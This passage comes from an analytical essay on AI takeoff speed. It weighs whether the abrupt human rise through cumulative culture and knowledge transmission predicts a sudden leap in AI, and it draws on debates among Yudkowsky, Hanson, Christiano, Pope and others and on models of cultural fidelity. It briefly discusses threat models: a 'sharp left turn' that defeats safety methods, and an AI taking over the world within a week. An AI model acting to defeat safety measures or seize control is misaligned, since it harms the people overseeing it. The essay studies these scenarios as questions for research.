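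Most of the men survived on palm nuts, which damaged their teeth. Six died of hunger or poisoning, and a British survey team with Cuna guides and canoes rescued the other 21. Henrich argues that despite their large brains, language, cooperation and strong motive, the men did not work out for themselves what any Cuna adult knew. He adds that monkeys live in the same forest without difficulty. He also says that even monkeys from elsewhere would probably outlast humans there, though nobody has tested this.

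Such cases are limited as evidence. People are more likely to remember expeditions that ended in disaster than ones that managed to feed themselves. Hunger and illness also left Strain's men with little time or strength for experiments, so their failure in an emergency doesn't show what people could discover over several years. The men also had a great deal of culture, though most of it was useless in a rainforest.

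The more important limitation is that the explorers' experience shows only that intelligence is not enough without local knowledge, which doesn't mean that local knowledge would be enough without human intelligence. A chimpanzee could not have learned as much from the Netsilik as Amundsen did when they taught him to sew skin clothing and drive dogs.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

Yudkowsky initially treats the causes of human success as competing explanations, so the more credit we give to one, such as large populations, the less is left for others, such as writing or better brains. He compares this to an investment portfolio whose total return we know. If the shares did very well, the bonds must have contributed less.

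He then gives the obvious reply that communication and individual intelligence depend on each other. If a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees could accumulate knowledge, but he doubts that they would understand linear algebra even in a million years. Equally, a brilliant person who had to start from nothing would never invent a nuclear reactor.

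When causes work together in this way, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose better communication alone would have doubled the power of apes, as would better reasoning alone, but the two together multiplied it by a thousand. Taking away either one would then remove almost the whole gain. A supporter of culture and a supporter of individual intelligence could each use the same facts to claim nearly all the credit.

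Research on orangutans suggests that the abilities to learn from others and to learn alone may also evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in similar surroundings in zoos. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as expected if selection for learning from others also improves the ability to learn alone. But they were also more cautious and better at restraining themselves, which may have helped them solve the problems, and a comparison of two species cannot rule out other explanations.

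This version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis weakens the argument from apes less than the version in Tomasello and Moll's desert-island example does. If learning from others also made our ancestors better at learning alone, individual minds did improve, although culture was the reason. But the size of the gap between a chimpanzee and a modern engineer is still a misleading measure of the effect of a better brain, because the two also differ in what they could learn from those around them.

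### Was culture a one-time gain?

Yudkowsky, arguing with himself, considers the possibility that even if culture required better brains, the ability to accumulate knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Nobody discovered electricity by individual brainpower alone. Speech and writing allowed people to build on the thinking of others, including people long dead. If most of the human advantage came from gaining that ability, further improvements to the brain would not bring the same advantage again, and the leap from ape to human would be no reason to expect an equal leap from human to AI.

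He replies that humans may barely have crossed the threshold. People share knowledge slowly and imperfectly, through speech, writing and years of teaching. They cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, or make thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts. AI systems might be able to do both. If humans are only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, most of the gain from sharing could still lie ahead.

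However, the first 1 percent of thinking that individuals share might matter more than the rest. Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation whose achievements depend on the largest body of thinking that any member can build on. There, a thousand individuals who share 1 percent of their thinking could achieve more than a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might still achieve less than a hundred million who share 1 percent.

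He gives no formula for this, but a simple one produces the same result:

usable thinking = 1 + s × (N − 1)

N is the number of individuals, s is the share of everyone else's thinking that each individual can use, and one unit is the amount of thinking an individual does alone.

| Individuals | Share of thinking they can use | Usable thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
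| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | about 99 million |

Without sharing, each individual can use only their own thinking, however large the population. In a population of a hundred million, going from no sharing to 1 percent multiplies the thinking each individual can use by about a million, while going from 1 to 99 percent multiplies it by only 99. This supports the idea that the largest gain came first, but a 99-fold gain would still be very large if AI systems could achieve it.

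The formula probably overstates the later gains, because it counts everyone's thinking as new, when people often duplicate one another's work. Henrich notes that several people independently came up with each of calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. If a hundred people have the same idea, sharing it among them adds little.

Yudkowsky raises a different objection, that the toy case would be a poor model of a nuclear chain reaction. In the Chicago reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. If knowledge grows similarly, with each discovery making others possible, a small improvement in sharing could matter a great deal long after the first 1 percent.

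He also asks why, if crossing the threshold brought most of the gain, printing seems to have been followed by larger gains than speech or writing. Printing let people share knowledge more widely, and the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries later. The example is suggestive, but much else changed in that time. If printing was an important cause, better sharing can bring large gains even after the threshold is crossed. Printing did not change anyone's brain, though, so it is not evidence that more intelligent individuals would bring similar gains.

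Yudkowsky also considers whether humans made a one-time gain by crossing a threshold in the generality of thought, but he finds this argument much weaker than the one about communication. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so greater generality would add nothing. The idea resembles a principle of computer science, that one sufficiently flexible computer can simulate any other. He objects that a person can simulate something without understanding it. Given unlimited time and paper, someone who cannot grasp linear algebra could carry out every step of a simulation of von Neumann's brain and still not understand linear algebra.

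He generally thinks that humans have probably crossed some important thresholds, but that it would be surprising if a species as young as ours had crossed them all. People cannot add hardware to their brains or rewrite their own algorithms, for example. This makes further large gains plausible but does not establish their size or speed. He admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or rule out a one-time gain. His 1 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured how close humans are to perfect sharing.

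### Hanson's emphasis on sharing

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about AI takeoff in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve its own system until it surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many minds that share what they find.

One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help them build better computer tools. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before these were widely known. Yet the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few important insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small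 improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson had a similar explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Different species can hardly exchange useful genes, so when our ancestors evolved better brains, the improvement could spread only as humans themselves spread. By contrast, people can copy each other's inventions, which has limited how far any inventor could get ahead. Chimpanzees may have fallen so far behind partly because they could not copy what had made humans successful, an explanation that does not require intelligence to have unusually high returns.

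Yudkowsky offered another explanation as a guess. Getting better at understanding others may have helped our ancestors understand themselves. That may have made language possible, and language then led to politics, which rewarded cleverness. Each change made the next more likely, so natural selection could produce a large difference in a short time without becoming stronger. He expected something similar once AI systems could do AI research. He also objected to comparing Engelbart's computer mouse to a larger prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in planning, because a mouse does not make its user more intelligent.

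Hanson was not convinced, and wrote that he had yet to understand Yudkowsky's argument from brain size. He reckoned that for an AI to go from unimportant to able to take over the world in a week, its capability would have to double about sixty times, or roughly once every three hours. He accepted that improvements can speed one another up, but said that growth usually involves dozens of factors and several feedback loops of this kind, and still tends to be steadily exponential overall. This is a reasonable objection to a takeoff that lasts a week, but it has less force against one that lasts several months, which would still be fast by the definition used here.

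Hanson also asked what would stop future innovations from spreading as earlier human ones had. Yudkowsky replied that even if AI systems traded improvements with one another, humans could not install a better cortical algorithm in their own heads. That is a good reason to expect humans to fall behind, as chimpanzees did. Hanson then asked why one AI system's discoveries would not soon spread to the others. Yudkowsky's point about humans does not answer this question, because systems with similar designs might be able to use the same improvements. Sharing could therefore prevent any one project from dominating while still allowing AI systems as a group to improve very quickly.

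## Whether AI development has the gap that culture closed

The argument that AI could advance as suddenly as humans did assumes that AI development shares whatever made the human rise so sudden. Christiano and Pope both doubt that it does. Christiano thinks natural selection did little to favour the abilities that later made humans powerful, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities all the time. Pope thinks humans rose so fast because they stopped losing most of what each generation learned, and that AI training has no loss of similar size to eliminate.

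### What natural selection favoured

A chimpanzee's survival depends on finding food, avoiding danger and getting along with other chimpanzees, and hardly at all on designing technology, doing science or building up a culture. Christiano therefore finds it unsurprising that fairly simple changes could make an ape much better at technology, science and culture, because natural selection had never strongly favoured those abilities. When our ancestors' circumstances changed and the abilities became useful, they improved quickly.

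Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection did not favour culture earlier, even though culture eventually helped humans take over the planet. Selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a trait for its benefits to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a lot.

Christiano's general rule is that selection gradually improves whatever it selects for, while other features can change abruptly. An engineer who cares only about a car's speed may raise it bit by bit, while engine noise doubles from one model to the next. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

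In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He argued that natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet those brains could also build nuclear reactors. Small changes can therefore bring competence in many fields at once, regardless of what selection favoured. He accepted that progress would look somewhat different if developers aimed for generality from the start, but saw no reason to assume that it would be smooth.

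This shows that such changes exist, but Christiano's claim is about how people will find them. Developers who are already looking for general ability may find weaker versions of them first. Yudkowsky also assumes that the changes improved reasoning in general. If the changes mainly made our ancestors better at learning from one another, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis holds, the counterpart in AI may be the ability to learn from human text, which language models have had for years.

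Differences among humans are harder for Christiano to explain. Von Neumann's brain was roughly the same size as other people's, yet he was far better than most at mathematics and technology. Christiano thinks his argument still applies to such differences, but less strongly, because natural selection came closer to favouring technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

### What developers might overlook

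In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tested Christiano's argument by estimating two probabilities. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He stressed that both figures were very rough.

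Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can pronounce words, have nothing like a simple language of their own. He considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
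|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human abilities of other kinds | 40% | Abilities may become far more useful quite suddenly |
| Natural selection did not directly favour the skills | 45% | Christiano is right about evolution |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without near-human abilities of other kinds | 15% | Some skills may arrive quickly once others are in place |

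Selection might fail to favour language because a speaker gains nothing without a listener, and listeners may be lied to. But Ngo pointed out that animals have evolved many kinds of helpful behaviour despite similar obstacles, often by helping relatives first. He still gave this explanation the most weight, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills in a few thousand years.

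His doubts about developers come partly from the history of AI. Many researchers dismissed neural networks after the publication of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about the networks' limits. Computers keep improving while researchers neglect a good idea, so if the idea works better with more computing power, discovering it late will bring a bigger jump. This is an example of an overhang, meaning unused resources or knowledge that a small change can suddenly put to use. However, big discoveries in other technologies have seldom caused sudden jumps in performance, even after long neglect. People can also make up for an AI system's missing skills, so it can be useful long before it is complete, whereas a wild animal has to manage everything itself.

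Ngo's figures imply a 15 percent chance that Christiano's argument is right, if it needs a yes to both questions and the answers are independent. One reader asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff if the chance was so low. Ngo replied that the argument covers only a small part of what matters for takeoff speed. He also found the two questions hard to separate, because clever enough developers might find a smooth route even where most routes involve jumps.

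Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought that Ngo had misplaced the disagreement. Simple changes could obviously make apes cultural, he said, or humans would hardly have evolved. He argued that the target of selection matters, not how well the process searches. His example was a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to study general relativity. The physicist's algebra improves suddenly because years of physics have made him good at mathematics, but his physics, which he has been working on all along, does not improve suddenly. Shah would expect smooth progress even from developers who searched as badly as natural selection does, as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

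Ngo answered that culture does eventually help animals to reproduce, so one could equally say that evolution selected badly for reproduction. Shah asked whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would actually have more offspring. If not, evolution was not selecting badly. To make the dispute more concrete, Ngo imagined breeding monkeys by choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected these monkeys to advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt.

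Shah is right that the target matters, but developers can't select for usefulness directly. They select for things they can measure and hope that other abilities follow. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, for example, and its ability to translate or write code was a by-product. Christiano's rule implies that by-products can improve abruptly, so his argument is strongest for abilities that developers train and test directly. If AI research becomes one of these abilities, progress in it should be fairly smooth, but an AI system that became good at research as a by-product of other training could surprise its developers.

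### A lifetime of learning, mostly lost

The AI researcher Nate Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden rise in the generality of AI systems that also defeats the methods people use to keep them safe. Soares and others cite human evolution as a precedent. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) offers a different explanation for the human leap. Pope argues that culture repaired an unusual flaw in evolution, and that AI development does not have this flaw.

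Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn disappears when they die. Their offspring inherit slightly different genes and start learning again from the beginning. Humans pass on some of their knowledge before they die, so the next generation can start further ahead. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic evolution, so once knowledge could accumulate across generations, progress sped up enormously, even if individual brains had barely changed.

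Pope estimates the size of this effect by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second, an update being one small adjustment from experience, and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

In the same 20 years, natural selection updates the genes once. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, the culture still gains about 126,000 updates per generation. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

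The result does not depend much on the share of knowledge that survives. Even if it were one in a million, culture would still be over a thousand times faster. Treating one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection is harder to justify. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more. But much of what a person learns is useless to anyone else, such as where they left a spear, and different people learn many of the same things. A generation of selection draws on the lives and deaths of a whole population.

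Perreault's measurements of artefacts gave culture a far smaller lead per generation. They don't refute Pope, because they tracked the dimensions of objects rather than knowledge. But Pope's figure of 100,000 is a rough calculation about learning, and no one has observed culture moving at that speed.

AI development would have the same gap as evolution if developers trained an enormous number of models, deleted each one and kept only slight adjustments to the design. But developers put most of a model's computing power into one large training run. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the preparatory tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run. One experimental method did train learners inside a larger learning process, and the inner part used 10 to 40 times as much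 computing power as the outer part. Other researchers later got similar results with almost none of the inner part's computing power.

Pope acknowledges that developers trained each new leading model from scratch, which looks like the same kind of waste. But each model used much more computing power than the last. Suppose every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor. All the earlier models together then used

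1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

or about 11 percent as much as the newest one. A developer who could recover all of that would gain 11 percent. This leaves out the experiments behind each model, but even if those used ten times as much as the models themselves, recovering them would only roughly double the total.

Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also gather new training data for themselves, for instance by running and analysing biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly make use of learning that was already happening but being lost.

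### Whether lost learning was the cause

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objects that animals were not losing everything they learned. Some teach and imitate, some pass on helpful microbes, and beavers leave their dams to later generations. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when a monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that monkeys already had the means to copy a great deal. If passing on more would have brought such large benefits, he finds it suspicious that the ability to do so did not evolve much sooner.

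Pope replied that these channels give each generation only a fixed advantage. Suppose that genes add one unit of useful information per generation. If parents also teach their young the same 100 units every time, the total after 1,000 generations is 1,100. If each generation instead adds 100 new units to what it learned, the total is 101,000. The first case is social learning and the second is cumulative culture. This distinction answers the objection that teaching and imitation are common, but it does not explain why only humans started to accumulate so much. Kulveit suspects that other animals could have passed on more knowledge, but that doing so brought no net benefit until something else changed.

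That change might have been fire, better cooperation or symbolic language. Kulveit illustrates the last kind of possibility with a fantasy world in which anyone who recites a particular sequence of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their evolutionary fitness by 50 percent. Our ancestors in this world have ample memory and can repeat long sequences to their children, but they don't know the right one. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ sequences, and getting 127 bits right achieves nothing. When somebody finds the right one, progress jumps, although nobody's capacity to pass on knowledge has increased. If human culture began with a discovery like this, AI systems with plenty of memory and computing power might also be one discovery away from a jump.

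In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) suggest why symbolic language might have been such a discovery. A code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so both have to appear together, along with feedback that keeps them working. A population that has only part of this arrangement may gain little from it and lose it again. They think life crossed a threshold like this only twice, at the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language. Their account is a conjecture supported by mathematical models, and they developed it to explain why technological civilisations might be rare in the universe. It doesn't transfer easily to AI, because language models learn a code that people already share and don't have to invent one.

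Kulveit also warns against inferring what started human culture from what is unusual about people today, since humans have evolved alongside their culture for roughly ten thousand generations. The differences between chihuahuas and wolves don't show what first led people to tame wolves. Similarly, children's remarkable ability to absorb knowledge may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Pope later said that the release of lost learning was necessary but not sufficient for rapid human progress. This is easier to defend than his original position, but it gives less reason to be confident that AI contains no comparable surprise.

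### Whether history counts as evidence

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what we can learn from human evolution. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Pope applied this test in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. According to Pope, people who cite the human leap treat it as nearly certain if learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps, and nearly impossible if they do not. Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way, because culture was bound to preserve so much learning that had previously been lost. If he is right, the leap is not evidence of a general tendency or against one.

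Doubts like Kulveit's weaken this conclusion but don't reverse it. Suppose we initially give a 10 percent chance to the idea that learning systems in general tend to leap, and a 50 percent chance to Pope's explanation of the human leap. Suppose also that the human leap would have been nearly impossible if both ideas were wrong. That leap is then twice as likely if the general tendency exists as if it doesn't, so the 10 percent rises to about 18 percent. On these invented figures, human evolution is some evidence for the general tendency, but not enough to make a leap in AI the most likely outcome.

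Mowshowitz reached a similar view. He argued that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely think a sudden leap in AI less likely, so the real history must make one more likely. Pope answered that the imagined history would overturn almost everything he believes about how learning systems improve, so he couldn't say what he would conclude from it.

Mowshowitz makes a stronger argument about what AI systems could do in future. He compares AI systems that do AI research to people who work out better ways to teach others, and AI systems that collect their own training data to people who write textbooks for their children. Pope says these human activities made culture so powerful. Even if AI systems took over research gradually, Mowshowitz expects the process to take a few years at most, which would be abrupt compared with the centuries of industrial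 civilisation. He also questions why the hidden resource must be billions of times larger than the visible one to cause trouble.

Pope accepts a moderate resemblance for data collection and a weak one for AI research. He adds that a system can learn from its own attempts only as far as it can tell good ones from bad. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It's much harder for scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies. Pope and Mowshowitz therefore disagree less about takeoff than about the use of history. Much of Mowshowitz's case for a fast takeoff rests on what many fast, capable AI researchers could do, so it doesn't depend on how humans evolved.

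### The overhang of human knowledge

Some readers of Pope's post accepted his account of human evolution but thought AI might still get a boost from culture, and a larger one than early humans did. Early humans had to build their culture almost from nothing, whereas AI systems have access to a huge stock of books, scientific papers and computer code. That stock could act as an overhang if AI systems can't yet make full use of it.

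One commenter suggested that above a certain level of understanding, this material suddenly becomes far more useful. He imagined giving many copies of his own mind at age 12 1,000 years to read the whole internet, and doubted that they would produce much of value. He thought copies of his mind at 19 might also fail, but had some chance of producing a great deal, because they might know how to choose what to read, divide up the work and build on one another's conclusions. If he is right, a modest improvement in a mind would make a very large difference to what it could learn.

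However, language models have always learned from human writing. Apes had no large store of recorded knowledge, so they gained little from being able to use one, and without that ability they could not create the store. AI systems already have such a store in human writing, and each improvement in reading has let them draw a little more from it. If developers use current models to choose better training data for later ones, they will also spread the gain from better judgement over several generations of models. These are reasons to expect AI systems to use up the overhang gradually, though they don't rule out a threshold of the kind the commenter described.

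This is also a different kind of overhang from the one in Pope's argument. AI systems can exhaust the stock of human writing, and learning everything in it would be a one-time gain. Pope describes a continuing loss, and a species that stops it progresses faster in every generation after that. AI systems could repeat the human leap in Pope's sense only if they were learning a great deal that they then failed to keep.

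### What deployed models still forget

Kulveit thinks AI systems fail to keep what they learn, and suggested a simple test using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A user teaches the model something new, or has it work something out, then opens a new chat and checks whether the model has retained it, as a person usually would.

The researcher Steven Byrnes made a related point in the discussion of Pope's post. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero also improved without human examples, by playing board games against itself, and became better than any human player within days. The language models of 2023 could do little of this. They could use new information within their context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, but this didn't change their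 weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. Byrnes thought a fast takeoff might begin when somebody got such learning to work reliably in a general system.

Part of this has since become routine. Developers give models problems in mathematics and programming, check the answers automatically, and adjust the weights to favour whatever succeeded. Models can therefore improve through practice, at least in fields where answers are easy to check. But this normally happens before release, and using a model does not by itself change its weights.

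*What is agent memory?* (Downes, 2026) describes memory as one of the biggest differences between language models and people. As of November 2026, models remembered nothing between conversations unless a separate system stored information and supplied it later. Downes argues that in a brain, the model and the memory are the same thing, and learning never stops. He considers it impractical to train a large model continuously because training takes so much energy and computing power.

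A deployed model is therefore more like the animals in Pope's argument than his description of training suggests. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises his view of AI training as something like one continuous lifetime, but each conversation with a deployed model is like a short life that ends without changing the model. Particular findings from the conversation are lost, such as the cause of a software fault or an approach that did not work. This differs from what an animal loses, because the model's weights do not change during a conversation and so there are no billions of updates to save.

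Developers can recover some of these findings by training later models on records of earlier work, so those findings are delayed rather than lost. The delay matters most when discoveries depend on one another. If a developer releases a new model every six months, and no one can build on a discovery until the next release, a chain of ten discoveries takes about five years. If every copy of a model could use a discovery at once, the chain would take only as long as the work. In practice, people already carry results from one session to the next, so the gain from better memory would be smaller than this example suggests.

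Memory systems can shorten the delay without retraining. They save notes outside the model and put relevant ones back into its context window, much as people use notebooks. But *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that these systems can make an agent worse. In one test, researchers reversed facts that an agent had already stored. An agent that added new notes to old ones and an agent that replaced each old entry with the latest both scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

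That test was deliberately hard on memory because every stored fact became false, so it doesn't show how much notes help when facts stay the same. It does show that saving everything is not enough for knowledge to accumulate. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously, which found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it. Human cultures have the same difficulty with outdated beliefs, but people keep testing what they were taught against their own experience, and their brains change as they do.

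Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights after release, would be closer to how people learn. Besides its cost, it can damage what a model already knows, and it could spread a mistake learned from one user to everyone else. If developers overcome these problems, AI systems will lose much less of what they learn, and Pope's comparison with a continuous lifetime will fit them better. The change would probably be much smaller than the one he attributes to human culture, because developers already preserve everything a model learns in training and can pass on part of what it learns afterwards.

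AI systems may have more to gain from learning faster than from forgetting less. In his comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope noted that human brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, which means much more efficient designs must be possible. A commenter on Pope's original post calculated that an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person from 10 trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that language models process) would have the equivalent of about 317,000 years of experience, at one token per second. Pope agreed that training such a system would cause an extremely fast takeoff, but he saw no particular reason to expect AI to reach human efficiency in a single jump.

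## How faithfully knowledge is passed on

Pope's explanation of the human leap depends on people passing on part of what they learn before they die, but Pope says little about how accurately they must do so. In mathematical models, a small reduction in errors can help a skill last for many more generations, which gives people more chances to improve it.

### How long a skill lasts

Suppose that someone invents a way of binding a stone point to a shaft and teaches it to one learner, who later teaches one other, and so on. Let f be the transmission fidelity, here the probability that a learner masters the skill. The first learner masters it with probability f and the second with probability f², because both lessons have to succeed. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who ever have the skill is

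1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

| Fidelity | Expected length of the chain | Expected improvements, if each person has a 2% chance of making one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 people | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 20 people | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 people | 2 |

Raising the chance that a lesson succeeds by 10 percent, from 0.90 to 0.99, cuts failures to a tenth, so the chain of teaching lasts ten times as long on average. At 20 years per generation, that is 2,000 years instead of 200. A skill gains more than one improvement on average before it disappears only if each generation is more likely to improve it than to fail to pass it on.

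Complicated skills are harder to keep. If a technique has ten steps and learners get each one right 99 percent of the time, they get all ten right only about 90 percent of the time. A population whose techniques grow more complex therefore has to teach more accurately just to avoid losing them.

If each person has only one teacher, a skill eventually dies out unless copying is perfect or something makes up for the losses. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, calculated how large the compensation would have to be. At a fidelity of 0.9, a skill would have to lengthen people's lives by more than 11 percent to survive at all, and by 111 percent for nine people in ten to have it. Reinvention could also replace the losses, but to keep the skill at nine people in ten, 47 percent of those who failed to learn it from others would have to discover it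 alone, and a skill that easy to discover would hardly need teaching.

A fidelity of 0.9 is already high. Birdsong is among the most accurately copied animal traditions, and young birds usually hear several tutors, yet the error rate is still 15 to 25 percent per generation.

### More than one teacher

Having several teachers changes the result. If a share x of adults have a skill and each learner tries to learn it from n adults chosen at random, the share of the next generation who have it is

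1 − (1 − fx)ⁿ

When the skill is rare, this is roughly n × f × x, so the skill spreads if n × f is greater than 1. In a population of constant size, if each learner has n teachers, each teacher has n learners on average, so each person who has the skill must pass it on to more than one other person on average.

With ten teachers per learner, a fidelity of only 0.23 is enough for 90 percent of people to have the skill. With two, the formula implies that the skill eventually disappears unless fidelity exceeds 0.5. Above that threshold, the implied share of people who keep the skill rises quickly, from 33 percent at a fidelity of 0.55 to 56 percent at 0.60 and 82 percent at 0.70.

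The calculation assumes that each attempt to learn has an independent chance of success. If someone fails because the craft is too hard for them, a second teacher will help less than the formula implies. Small groups can also lose a skill by chance even when fidelity is above the threshold.

Enquist and colleagues found that it is usually a mistake for learners to find the most successful person and copy only them. With ten attempts and a fidelity of 0.5, this would be the best strategy only if having the skill made a person more than 512 times as likely to be successful.

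### Simulated cultures

Cumulative culture also requires people to build new skills out of old ones. Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated this process in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Each culture started with two of ten simple traits that people could invent from scratch. At every step, the population invented another simple trait, combined two existing ones, modified one or lost one. The researchers ran each culture for 5,000 steps and varied the probabilities of the four events. They used the rate of loss to represent fidelity, because traits last longer when people copy them more accurately.

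When more than half of all events were losses, some cultures had periods with no traits at all. At exactly half, traits accumulated a little, and at 40 percent they accumulated far more. A single measure of cumulative culture combined the number, complexity and usefulness of traits. Taken separately, the rate of loss explained 75 percent of the variation in this measure, the rate of combination 30 percent and the rate of modification about 10 percent. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

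The position of the threshold follows mostly from arithmetic. If half of all events are losses, a culture loses traits as fast as it gains them. At 40 percent, it has a net gain of about one trait every five steps, or a thousand over the whole simulation. Better evidence that loss matters most comes from a second set of simulations, in which the four rates varied independently. The ranking of the creative processes is less certain, because modification had a larger effect than combination only in the second set. The model can't show how accurately people have to copy, because it doesn't convert rates of loss into rates of error. Lewis and Laland noted that nobody had measured the typical fidelity of imitation, teaching or any other kind of social learning.

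In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) also let brain size and learning habits evolve. Their simulation began with 50 groups of ten individuals and ran for 200,000 generations. Larger brains could hold more knowledge but made death more likely unless they held enough of it. Fidelity here meant the average share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquired. The researchers counted a culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the culture's average level of knowledge alone.

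When everybody began as a social learner, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 0.85. The threshold was nearly 1 when everybody began by learning alone, which is closer to how most animals live. Copying can't easily become common until individuals have discovered enough to be worth copying. This may help explain why many animals learn from one another but few build on what they learn.

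These thresholds are not estimates for real species. The researchers deliberately put social learning at a disadvantage by denying some social learners a second chance to learn, which probably exaggerated the fidelity required. The figure of 0.85 does not conflict with the lower figures of Enquist and colleagues, because they defined fidelity differently, as the chance of learning a whole skill from one teacher.

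Individual learning was also important in the simulation. Copying had trouble spreading when individuals learned very well alone, but if they learned badly, there was less to copy and brains stayed smaller, even though copying could spread. The most favourable path began with a species of fairly clever individuals, who then became very good at learning from one another.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

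Experiments can show how much different kinds of teaching improve fidelity. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015), 184 students learned to strike sharp flakes from flint, as early hominins did. They learned in chains of up to five or ten people, the first from a trained experimenter and each of the others from the person before. Each had five minutes to learn and earned more for making good flakes. In the conditions that allowed teaching, they also earned more if their pupils did well.

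The researchers ran six chains under each of five conditions. Some learners saw only the finished flakes, and others could watch their tutor but not interact. In basic teaching, tutors could slow down, turn to give a better view or adjust the learner's grip. The last two conditions added gestures and then speech. The estimates for the first learner in a chain were:

| What the learner had | Usable flakes per 100 strikes | Share of flakes that were usable |
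|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 3 | 55% |
| A tutor to watch | 4 | 58% |
| Basic teaching | 6 | 72% |
| Teaching with gestures | 7 | 72% |
| Teaching with speech | 10 | 73% |

Learners whose tutors could speak had roughly three times the success rate per strike of learners who saw only finished flakes, while watching a tutor made little difference. The strike is fast, and an observer can easily miss the angle of the stone or the point of impact. A tutor who can talk can name both, and the learner can use the same words to teach the next person.

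But by the fifth person, performance was similar in every condition. Learners soon lost the idea that the angle of the stone's edge matters, although advice to strike near the edge survived longer. This is roughly what the models predict for chains in which each person has only one teacher. The experiment therefore shows that teaching slows the loss of knowledge, but it doesn't show that teaching causes knowledge to accumulate.

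Five minutes is also very little time for a craft that takes years to master. Morgan and colleagues suspected that longer practice would at first widen the differences between conditions, but accepted that the differences might eventually disappear. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes apprentices in the village of Langda, New Guinea, who begin learning to make stone adzes at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill.

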